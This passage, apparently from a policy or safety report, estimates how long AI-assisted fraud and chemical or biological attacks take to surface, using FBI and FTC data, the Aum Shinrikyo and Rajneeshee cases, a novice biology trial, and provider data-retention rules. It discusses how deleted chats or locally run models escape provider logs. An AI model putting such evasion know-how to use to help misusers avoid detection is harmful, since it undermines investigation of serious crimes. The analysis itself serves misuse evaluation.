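In a scheme that began before ChatGPT existed, an Arizona woman kept company laptops at her home so that overseas workers would appear to be in the United States, according to US court records. The Justice Department said the scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023, involved more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. Prosecutors made the charges public in May 2024, and a court sentenced her in July 2025.

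A salary paid at the start of that scheme could therefore have come about 43 months before the public charges. This is the longest possible gap, not a typical one, because companies hired workers at different times and some may have dismissed them quickly. ChatGPT was unavailable for roughly the first two-thirds of the scheme. The case is a useful baseline for how long such a fraud can last, but it does not measure the delay after AI use.

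AI can shorten the preparation delay by helping a worker apply for more jobs and pass the tests sooner. But if it also helps the worker do the job competently, the employer has less reason to investigate, and the discovery delay may grow.

The FBI's complaint figures capture little of this activity. The FBI says it identified dozens of victim companies through complaints, which is few compared with the thousands of workers. The comparison is rough, because one worker can have several employers and many of those employers are outside the United States. The FBI also recorded 691 employment complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $13 million. In discussing these complaints, it describes applicants who used altered voices in online interviews and were sometimes detected because their lip movements did not match the sound.

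The FBI defines employment fraud as occurring when someone believes they have a legitimate job and loses money or unknowingly launders it. That definition fits a cheated jobseeker much better than a company that hired an impostor. The FBI also says that dollar losses in AI-related employment cases do not seem significant, because the aim generally appears to be access to private networks. A company that received satisfactory work may not count the salary as a loss.

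### How the FBI records AI use

The FBI received just over one million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. About 2% of the complaints (22,364) carried the label "AI Related", and they accounted for about 4% of the losses ($893 million). The FBI's comparison tables have no equivalent figures for 2023 or 2024, so the label cannot yet show a trend.

| Type of complaint | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
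|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

The label means only that the report refers to AI. Someone who exchanged messages with a false profile for six months may have no idea whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, and will probably not mention AI, so the count can be too low. It can also be too high. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, describes companies that made false claims about how much people could earn with their AI products. A complaint about a worthless AI trading program would refer to AI even if nobody had used AI to commit the fraud.

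The FBI says the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because the same figures would appear if most investment scammers still wrote their own messages. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to examine a sample of scams using the scammers' seized devices or provider records.

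The FBI received more than 60 complaints a day that mentioned AI in 2025, so it is implausible that AI-assisted fraud as a whole went through a period without incidents. A developer that reports no known harm from fraud can only mean that nobody has linked a known fraud to its system. The FBI's published tables do not break down complaints by AI system.

### Losses that nobody reports

The FTC's database contains 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. About half of that money went to investment scams. The database includes some of the complaints made to the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count those complaints twice.

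Both totals leave out most victims. In its report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) cites survey research in which only 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Another study compared customer records from nine FTC cases with the complaint database. On average, 2.0% of customers appeared in the database in cases where the mean loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

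The FTC used these rates to estimate the true cost of fraud in 2024. If the database captures 2.0% of a group's losses, the true loss is the reported loss divided by 0.02. The high estimate applies the 6.7% rate to all losses of $1,000 or more. The low estimate assumes that everyone who lost at least $10,000 reported the loss.

| Loss per person | Reported, 2024 | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
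| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| FTC total | about $12.7 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The two totals differ only in the bottom row, which covers losses of $10,000 or more. None of the nine cases had an average loss that large, so the 6.7% rate is a guess for that group, and the FTC calls the low estimate very conservative. This group matters most for long investment scams. People who lost at least $10,000 were 13% of those who reported a loss, but they lost 93% of the money.

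In a more recent FTC report, people aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, and the agency estimated their true losses at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to the International Business Times UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*. The article notes that the figures do not establish how much AI contributed to the increase in losses.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts total losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion and losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Each figure is about seven times the corresponding FBI figure, which suggests that the group applied the same multiplier to both. If so, the $6.3 billion accounts for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that the scammer had used AI. The group says that AI-enabled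 fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI's overall total already includes its AI-related losses, so the two estimates should not be added.

These reporting rates limit what a period without incidents can show, even with perfect attribution. If only 6.7% of victims report, and police could identify the AI system in every report, an evaluator would still not hear directly from the other 93.3%. In practice, many of the complaints that do arrive will not mention AI.

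### An annual total and a three-month window

Suppose a developer releases a system on 1 September 2025 and looks for harm until the end of November. The FBI published its 2025 figures on 6 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. That was more than four months after the window closed. The total also covered the eight months before the release and the month after the window, so even a large effect in those three months would have been mixed with nine months of other complaints.

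The FBI's annual report counts the complaints received during the year, so waiting for it does not solve the problem. If someone joined a fake trading group in October 2025, made a last payment in January and complained in March, the complaint would appear in the 2026 figures. If the FBI keeps to the same timetable, it will publish those in spring 2027, about a year and a half after the first contact. A complaint filed during the window may also concern a scam that someone prepared long before the system's release, so it does not necessarily reflect harm that began with use of the system during the window.

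Fraud reports also change too quickly for the effect of one AI system to stand out. Investment complaints to the FBI rose by 52% in 2025, from 47,919 to 72,984. If a new chatbot had contributed to $100 million in reported losses that year, the harm would have been serious, but the losses would have been less than 0.5% of the annual total, and nobody could have found them by comparing one year with the next.

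The FTC also publishes interactive figures during the year, so an evaluator can see whether a type of fraud is growing without waiting for the annual figures. But faster publication shortens only the last step of the delay, and the figures still omit victims who haven't noticed the fraud.

### Frauds that take hours

Some frauds happen quickly, and AI may make some faster. In a "distress" scam, a caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative who urgently needs money. The scam depends on the victim paying before checking the story, because a call to the real relative can expose the lie. The first contact, the payment and the realisation could therefore all happen within a few hours, although the official figures do not measure this interval.

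Some other scams unfold almost as quickly. The FTC describes an older person who received an email in May 2024 that claimed to come from the agency, called the number it gave and wired $75,000. The person soon realised it was a fraud and reported it, and the FBI got the receiving bank to freeze the full amount. In 2025 the FBI began 3,900 such attempts to recover money, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved. These cases are a small sample that favours short delays, because the FBI is more likely to attempt a recovery when the victim reports promptly. But they show that a victim can pay and then report the fraud to the authorities while the money is still in the account.

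Three months is a long time for frauds like these. If a voice-cloning tool had been widely available for all three months, and a careful check of complaints and bank reports found no distress scams linked to it, that would be real evidence that few had occurred. Victims are also more likely to suspect AI when they have heard a relative's voice say something the relative never said. The evidence would still depend on whether victims reported the call and whether anyone could tell which tool had produced the voice.

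This is a good objection to the claim that a short window shows nothing about fraud, but it applies to a small part of the known losses. Victims reported just over $5 million in losses to distress scams in 2025, less than 1% of the losses in AI-related complaints, while investment scams accounted for 71%. Small losses may be especially likely to go unreported, so the true share of distress scams could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to rival that of the slow frauds.

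It is unclear whether AI shortens each fraud. A chatbot can write a false profile in seconds, but the scammer still has to gain the victim's trust, and makes more money the longer the victim keeps paying. AI may mainly allow one scammer to deceive more people at once, which would increase the number of victims without much change in how long each fraud lasts.

A larger campaign could nevertheless come to light sooner, because only one victim has to notice and complain. At the 6.7% reporting rate, a campaign with 200 victims would eventually produce about 13 reports, and the first might arrive within weeks even if most victims took a year to notice. That report would probably include a phone number, a website or a payment address, but it would be much less likely to lead police to the chat in which the scammer asked for the script.

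## Measuring the delay in chemical and biological weapons development

The preparation delay is likely to be longer for chemical and biological weapons than for the shootings and scams described so far. A fraudster can send a message on the same day that a chatbot writes it. Someone who asks for help with a chemical or biological weapon still has to find trained people, premises and materials, learn practical laboratory skills, get through failed trials and plan an attack, and many of these steps depend on earlier ones. The discovery delay can also be longer, because a deliberate outbreak of disease may look like a natural one.

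There are few cases to learn from. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) cites an estimate that biological attacks make up only 0.02% of all terrorist attacks in history. The cases with the best-documented dates happened long before chatbots existed, so they show how long the work took without AI. An evaluator has to judge the effect of AI from other evidence.

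### Aum Shinrikyo, 1989 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give the most detailed account of this work in *オウム真理教*, a case study also published in English as *Aum Shinrikyo*. They interviewed former members, including some under sentence of death. The prison interviews lasted an hour at most, the authorities did not allow recordings, and the head of the biological programme did not take part. Some of the dates therefore rest on a few people's recollections well over a decade after the events.

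Around the start of November 1989, Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided to kill a lawyer who represented members' families. He asked his followers which poison was the strongest, a question much like a misuse query to an AI model. One of them named botulinum toxin. The group did not have any, and on 4 November it killed the lawyer, his wife and their young son by other means. In February 1990, after his political party lost badly in a parliamentary election, Asahara ordered four followers to obtain the bacterium that makes the toxin.

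Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?*, dates the first attempt to April 1990, about two months after the election. It seems to have hurt nobody, and the police did not notice it. That autumn they arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud in a land purchase, without knowing that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, says the group took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed work in 1992, this time with anthrax. Its 1993 anthrax attacks failed, as did a second round of attempts with botulinum toxin.

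Aum had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. Its members first made some in 1993, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Aum was building a large sarin plant from about November 1993 to late December 1994, according to *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice. On 9 May 1994, followers tried to kill another lawyer with sarin. On 27 June they released it in Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring about 140. On 20 March 1995 they attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800.

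| Time since the question about poisons | State of the weapons programmes | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (February 1990) | No known work yet | None |
| 6 months (May 1990) | First botulinum attack has failed | None |
| About 1 year (late 1990) | Facilities dismantled after the arrests | Arrests over a land purchase |
| About 3 years (late 1992) | Work restarted, now on anthrax | None |
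| 4 years (November 1993) | Biological attacks have failed again, sarin plant begun | Complaints about a smell in Tokyo |
| 4 years 8 months (June 1994) | Sarin attack in Matsumoto | Eight deaths |
| 5 years 4 months (March 1995) | Sarin attack in Tokyo | 13 deaths |

Suppose Asahara had put his question to a chatbot, and the provider had flagged it. After a year, the provider would have known of no attack, and an informant inside the group would have reported that the programme had shut down. The flag would also have identified the wrong weapon, since the poison in the answer never killed anyone, so far as is known. About four years after the question, the group first made sarin, the chemical it used to kill people in Matsumoto and Tokyo.

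As with the Tumbler Ridge chats, the length of the delay depends on the starting point. The first sarin attack on the ministry's list came four and a half years after the question, 16 to 28 months after the restart in 1992, and four to 16 months after the first production of sarin. The last two figures are ranges because Bleek gives only the year of each starting event. When the shortest of these intervals began, the group already had money, buildings and a trained chemist.

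Once the group had a working weapon, it attacked often. The ministry's list, which covers only Asahara's convictions, contains three attacks with sarin and three with VX, another nerve agent, all within 315 days. For more than four years before that, Aum's chemical and biological weapons had killed nobody, as far as is known. Anyone who had expected that to continue would have been badly wrong, because the failures were part of the preparation. Danzig and colleagues also treat early failures by a persistent group as a warning.

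The attack Aum was preparing for would have come even later. The first edition of the case study said the plant had produced a small amount of sarin. The second edition withdraws this claim and concludes that the sarin came from laboratory work and that the plant never reached production. Japan's Ministry of Justice describes the plant as nearly complete and says the group had put in raw materials and was operating it, which fits a plant that ran but did not yet work properly. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and an insider in the weapons work, thought Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

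### Where the time went

Recruitment accounted for part of the delay. The World Religions and Spirituality Project credits two members with making sarin in 1993. One of them, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in chemistry but did not join the group full-time until September 1991, and he then spent about a year on religious training. He could not have given the weapons his full attention until more than two and a half years after the election defeat.

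The police also delayed the group unintentionally. The 1990 arrests concerned land, but the group abandoned its facilities and did not resume work until 1992. Danzig and colleagues conclude that even intermittent or expected police attention greatly hindered the programmes. Such delays depend on local events, so another group with the same plans and skills could be a year or two faster or slower.

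Aum also made choices that slowed it down. A small circle of leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from people with better skills. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma. Aum also gave authority to people poorly placed to make technical decisions. Bleek thinks the failures had as much to do with bungling as with the inherent difficulty of the task, and that a future group may be more competent.

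Five years is therefore a poor estimate of how long such a project must take. Most groups may need longer, since few have had Aum's money or freedom from police attention. Many would presumably give up after the first failures.

### The stages that AI might shorten

AI can clearly reduce the time spent reading. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 for biological risks in 2023, it said a main concern was that the model could reduce the time users spend on research (Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The same article describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots took less than an hour to give students a list of possible pandemic pathogens and advice on what to do next. But Asahara also got his answer quickly, from a follower, and it did not bring him much closer to a working weapon.

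Lentzos and colleagues argue that biological work involves long trial and error because living organisms change and respond to how people handle them. They see skill as a greater barrier than getting the materials. When he presented the first edition of the Aum study, Richard Danzig similarly said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Center for a New American Security, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). But he thought a trained person could make a chemical weapon by following a recipe. If he is right, written advice from a chatbot should speed up a chemical project more than a biological one.

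Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risks at the University of Cambridge, expects AI to help most at the design stage. A would-be attacker would still have to test the result repeatedly in the real world, and she calls moving from the computer to the laboratory a significant pinch point. She thinks interactive instruction, laboratory automation and more standardised biological methods could ease this constraint by reducing the need for skills that people now learn by practice.

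Outside the laboratory, as in the violent attacks, faster answers may do little to shorten the time people spend obtaining materials and deciding whether to act. Aum also lost well over a year after the 1990 arrests, and better technical advice would not have removed its leaders' fear of a raid.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on how AI affects hands-on work is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour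 sessions.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For estimating delay, the more important result is that 144 of the 153 participants had not finished after eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Some might have finished with more time, so the trial gives only a minimum completion time for most participants.

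The eight weeks do not translate directly into a delay for a real project. The sessions add up to 156 hours, about four working weeks, and participants could not study between them. Hong and colleagues released some tasks later than others, and the 144 include people who dropped out. A determined person working full days might therefore go faster. But a real project would also need time for work that the trial left out. Participants did not have to find premises, buy anything or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project.

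Participants who used AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average than the others, and needed fewer attempts. The trial found no significant time saving on the other tasks. On one of these, the AI users made their first request for materials sooner, but the models often gave wrong answers, and both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

The AI group also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of the AI group reached the step. If this holds outside the trial, AI may increase the number of people who are partway through a project without doing much to speed up the first success. Those people would cause no harm during a short observation window, but some might cause harm later.

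The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made these novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A tenfold improvement therefore looks very unlikely.

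The trial also tested models that are now old. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. The results appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session, by which time developers had released newer systems. No comparable trial seems to have tested the models of 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Applying the result to a current model assumes that better answers would not have helped these novices much more.

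A prosecuted chemical or biological plot with dated chat logs would be more direct evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described misuses that included biological weapons research, but such reports can usually give dates only for the queries. If the provider closes an account before any attack, the time from the queries to the closure is a minimum for the delay, as with the foiled plots in the section on violence.

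### Attacks that looked like something else

In 1984 followers of the spiritual leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, wanted to win a county election by making residents too ill to vote. Turner and colleagues date the idea to late summer. On 29 August members gave contaminated water to visiting officials, one of whom spent four days in hospital. In September they contaminated food at ten restaurants in the town of The Dalles. The first cases appeared on 9 September, and 751 people fell ill.

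Doctors identified the disease as salmonella within four days, and on 25 September the authorities closed the town's salad bars. But in November investigators attributed the outbreak to improper food handling, even though the source differed between restaurants. On 28 February 1985, 172 days after the first cases, Congressman James Weaver said in a speech that somebody had deliberately poisoned the town, and pointed to the commune, but many people dismissed him as paranoid.

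The authorities recognized the outbreak as deliberate in the autumn of 1985, when Rajneesh publicly accused his former secretary of the poisonings and investigators searched the commune's laboratory. They found a sample that matched the outbreak, and several members confessed. The discovery delay is a little under six months if Weaver's speech counts as recognition, and about a year if it does not. The investigators' paper, *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), appeared almost 13 years after the outbreak.

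Aum's anthrax release in Tokyo took longer to discover. On 1 July 1993, residents of the Kameido district saw mist coming from the roof of the group's building and made 118 complaints about the smell. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, report that officials collected samples but did not test them for bacteria, because nobody suspected a biological attack. The police learned of the release only during the investigation that followed the 1995 subway attack, and the public learned of it on 23 May 1996, almost three years after it happened.

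Investigators took about two years to recognise the release, and the delay in disclosing it took up most of the third. Confirmation came later still, after the local authorities agreed in November 1999 to let a laboratory test the one remaining sample. It contained an anthrax strain used in animal vaccines. Researchers telephoned 39 medical facilities near the building that year and found no related illness. Takahashi and colleagues give several likely reasons, including that the strain is generally harmless to healthy people.

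The accounts differ on the release date by a few days, which makes no difference to a delay of two years. Olson puts the release in late June 1993, while Takahashi and colleagues put it in July. The first complaints about the smell came on 29 June, so Olson and Takahashi's group may be counting from different days.

Authorities recognised the Oregon attack only after the Rajneesh commune had fallen apart, and the attack in Kameido, Tokyo, only after Aum had committed a worse crime. Otherwise, officials might still attribute the Oregon illnesses to poor food handling and regard the Kameido attack as just a bad smell. Because both delays come from cases that were eventually solved, the average delay across all such attacks could be longer.

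### Knowing the crime but not the culprit

The first anthrax letters sent to American media offices and politicians in 2001 carried postmarks of 18 September, and investigators knew by mid-October that the attack was deliberate. They did not name a culprit until August 2008, almost seven years after the first letters, when they identified Bruce Ivins, a government biodefence researcher. He had died days earlier, so no court tested the case against him. The Justice Department had previously called a different scientist a "person of interest" and later cleared him.

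*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes the letters as the only successful bioterrorism attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period. They are hard to use as a measure of preparation time because, according to investigators, Ivins already had the training, the laboratory and the anthrax from years of ordinary work before he had any reason to plan an attack.

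The sarin attack in Matsumoto also shows how a false lead can add to the delay. The police first suspected a local man who had reported the gas and whose wife was among the victims. They cleared him after the Tokyo attack, which came 266 days after Matsumoto.

If any of these attackers had used a chatbot, investigators would not have known which account to examine until they had a suspect. The wait would have been about a year in the Oregon case and several years for the anthrax letters. A provider could shorten the wait by searching its records for relevant conversations, if it still had them.

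### A minimum delay

Some kinds of harm have a *minimum delay*, the shortest time in which a person who gets help could realistically cause the harm. An observation window shorter than this would contain no incidents whether or not anyone had started a weapons project, so it provides no evidence about such projects. The minimum matters more than the average when judging a short window.

The historical cases suggest that the shortest delay before an attempted attack is a matter of weeks. The Oregon group went from an idea to its first poisonings within one summer, and Aum attempted its first attack about two months after its election defeat. But the Oregon commune already had a medical clinic, a laboratory and a nurse in charge, and it used a common germ that killed nobody. Aum's 1990 attempt failed completely. Neither case shows that two months is enough for an untrained group to build a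 weapon that could kill many people.

For a person or small group that wants to cause mass casualties and starts without training, premises or materials, a reasonable minimum is six to twelve months from the decisive query to the harm. This range is a judgement, and no known case of this kind has been so fast. Six months is the estimate if the group finds premises and materials while it is still learning, learns as quickly as the few successful participants in the Hong trial, and needs only one round of failed tests. Twelve months allows for the group doing these steps one after another, or for a second round of failed tests. Aum, with far more money and people, took several years.

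The delay can be shorter than this range. Someone with a working laboratory and the right training might need only one to three months, and an insider who already has a dangerous material could need less. A crude poisoning could follow within weeks. The decisive query can also come late. If a group has worked for two years before asking a chatbot about the last problem holding it up, a delay measured from that query leaves out most of the preparation.

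The lower end of the range should come down if a new trial finds that most novices can finish the laboratory tasks within a few weeks, or if automated laboratories start to do the work that novices find hardest. The six to twelve months cover only the time until the harm occurs. If the attack looks like an ordinary outbreak, as it did in Oregon, it could take another year for anyone to recognize it as an attack.

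## Checking whether the AI use would be found

An evaluator who has estimated these delays also needs the trace probability, q, because nobody will ever link some harms to AI. Investigators usually see the chats only after they notice a harm, identify a suspect, and search that person's devices or ask a provider about the account. In February 2026, police in Seoul were investigating a woman over the deaths of two men who had each gone to a motel with her. According to The Korea Herald's *Suspect used ChatGPT in planning drug killings*, they found that she had asked ChatGPT beforehand whether sleeping pills and alcohol could be a fatal combination. She admitted putting her medication in the men's drinks but denied that she meant to kill them. Police already suspected her when they found the questions, but they sought a murder charge instead of a lesser one because the questions helped to show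 her intent.

Some of her alleged victims became known even later. The police knew of three men in February. By the verdict on 27 August, the charges covered six, according to The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026). The court convicted her of murdering two and injuring three, and acquitted her of harming the sixth. If the police had never identified her, some of these poisonings might never have been recorded as crimes, let alone as AI-assisted ones.

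If nobody identifies a poisoner or fraudster, there will be no AI-linked case. Outsiders learn of such a case only if somebody recognises the harm as deliberate, identifies a suspect and looks for AI use. A record of that use must also still exist, and somebody must link it to the suspect and publish the finding.

### Finding a suspect, then looking for chats

People recognise most violent attacks as deliberate, but not every poisoning or fraud. A suspect is also easier to identify after a violent attack, because the attacker has to be there or leave something behind, while a scammer can work from another country under a false name.

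OpenAI (2026) expects investigators to have a suspect before they ask for chats. Its policy on government data requests requires an agency to identify the account unambiguously and state the period of interest. In the United States, the agency also needs a warrant or an equivalent order to get the chats themselves. A detective investigating a poisoning would struggle to meet those conditions without a suspect.

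There has been at least one exception. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that required OpenAI to search for an unknown user by his prompts. Gizmodo reports that, in what seems to be the same case, agents also had the suspect's conversations with an undercover officer and information from military recruiters. Such a search works only if investigators already know what somebody typed, which they usually wouldn't without some contact with the suspect.

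Once they have a suspect, investigators still need a reason to look for AI use. Chats can help prove intent in a killing, but in a fraud, bank records and messages to the victims may be enough for a conviction, so the police may not check whether an AI wrote the script.

Few fraud investigations seem to get this far, judging by the number of requests OpenAI receives. In the second half of 2025, governments made 75 requests for the content of users' chats, and OpenAI supplied data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. Those requests could concern any crime. Over the whole of 2025, the FBI alone received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI. The comparison is rough, because one account can hold the scripts for hundreds of victims, many scammers use other companies' tools, and police can read chats on a seized phone without asking the provider. But the gap is so wide that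 investigators have probably seen the chats behind only a small share of AI-assisted frauds.

### How long the record lasts

A provider can only hand over chats it still has. The current retention rules for consumer accounts are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *US privacy policy* (2026), Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

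| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Kept until the user deletes them | No fixed period; the user can delete them at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Chats the user deletes | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons | Erased from storage within 30 days, with similar exceptions | The user can delete them at any time; no number of days given |
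| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours |
| Flagged or reviewed chats | OpenAI may keep content or accounts it has banned for longer; no period given | Up to 2 years for flagged chats, and up to 7 years for their safety scores | Up to 3 years for chats that people have reviewed; abuse data may last longer |

The effect of these rules depends on what the user does. Suppose investigators ask a provider for a chat one, four or eight months after the misuse query, and no court or police request has stopped its deletion.

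| What happened to the chat | After one month | After four months | After eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved in ChatGPT or Claude, never deleted | Available | Available | Available |
| Saved in Gemini with the default setting | Available | Available | Available |
| Saved in Gemini with the three-month setting | Available | Gone | Gone |
| Deleted the same day from ChatGPT or Claude, never flagged | Gone or about to go | Gone | Gone |
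| Temporary chat in Gemini, never flagged | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Flagged in Claude, then deleted | Probably available | Probably available | Probably available |
| Led to a ban from ChatGPT | Possibly available | Possibly available | Possibly available |

The delay was roughly four months in Palm Springs and in the Finnish stabbing, and eight months passed between the ban and the attack in Tumbler Ridge. If those attackers had deleted each chat as soon as they finished it, the provider would probably have had only what it had flagged by the day of the attack. Their records survived, but we can infer little from that about how many attackers delete their chats, because a case in which the attacker deleted everything would be much less likely to become known as AI-assisted.

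The date of the deletion can matter more than the date of the query. If an attacker deletes months of chats on the morning of an attack, the provider may still have them for up to 30 days. Investigators in Palm Springs found the AI records within 18 days, so they might have recovered chats deleted on the day of the attack. If a fraudster deletes his chats on the day he takes the money, they are much more likely to be gone before anyone looks for them, because the victim may not notice for months.

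Police can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days and then for another 90, but this doesn't recover data the company has already erased. A court order in a lawsuit can also change what a company keeps, as OpenAI explained to its users during a dispute with the New York Times.

Besides the provider's copy, a user's phone or laptop may hold screenshots or copied text, and deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete a file the user saved separately. If only the provider's copy is left, it lasts longest when the provider had already noticed a problem. Queries that the safety systems missed are the most likely to be deleted on the ordinary schedule, so the surviving logs overstate the share of misuse that those systems catch.

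A person can avoid provider logs entirely by running a model on their own computer. Some developers publish their models' files, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. No company receives the user's questions, so no company can flag, store or later search them, and investigators have to seize the computer before the user erases the history. The developer may not even know who is using the model, so its statement that it knows of no misuse is very weak evidence that none has occurred.

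Investigators must also tie a surviving record to a person. Several people may share an account, and a banned user can open a new one, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so it can keep a reviewed chat for three years without the chat showing who wrote it.

### What incident databases collect

Even if the police find the chats, an outside evaluator may never hear of them, because public incident databases depend mainly on news reports.

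The AI Incident Database collects news coverage and combines reports of the same event into one entry. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, says that journalists cover only some of the harms that occur and that some of their stories never reach the database. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, but Atherton says that closer media attention accounts for part of the overall rise in incidents. More coverage can therefore raise the count even if harm hasn't increased, and harm that journalists miss can increase without changing the count.

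The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger monitor that groups news stories and attaches AI-generated explanations. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined these two collections with a third and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, more than two-thirds of them from the OECD monitor. They then compared 1,901 of the incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them there. Companies are unlikely to mention one user's crime in a securities filing, and the figure would not reflect threat reports on their websites. It still suggests that the databases would contain very few incidents if they relied on companies' reports to investors.

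Many entries also lack the dates needed to measure a delay. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues had no date for the start of the harm, so they used the incident's date in the database. In a slow fraud, these two dates could be many months apart, and neither is the date of the misuse query.

The Palm Springs bombing shows that even a well-documented case can be hard to find. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* is based on two news stories and the Justice Department's announcement. It gives the date of the attack but not of the chat, and lists the developer only as "Large language model developers". An automatic classifier labeled AI the main cause of the harm and the outcome "Unintentional", although the bomber attacked the clinic deliberately. A search for intentional misuse by a person, or for incidents linked to a particular company, would miss it.

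Booth reports that the AI developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Atherton explains that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the reports name the platform's owner, Meta, but not the tool the scammer used to make the scam. A database search for one company's model could therefore find nothing even if criminals had used that model in several of the recorded scams.

Some entries concern a different kind of harm. OECD's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* (2026) treats the loss of privacy and the legal penalties as the harm, not the crimes the chats helped prove. An evaluator who counts entries without reading them could mistake it for a case of misuse.

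### What developers must report

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, even if no journalist has found them. Booth notes that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the laws' thresholds.

Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public. Serious incidents include deaths and serious injuries that a system directly or indirectly led to. In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, providers generally have at most 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, and less if somebody has died. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report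 serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Misuse mainly counts when a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law also counts only certain kinds of incident, such as those involving expert-level help with a biological weapon. An ordinary investment scam or a school shooting would not qualify.

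Both laws count the reporting deadline from when the developer learns of an incident, which may be long after the harm. In the invented investment fraud, prosecutors filed charges on 3 March 2026. If a 15-day rule covered a fraud of this size and the developer learned of it only when the charges were filed, the developer's report would be due on 18 March, 430 days after the first query. If the police had never found the chats, the developer could have complied with the law without filing a report.

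### An estimate with invented numbers

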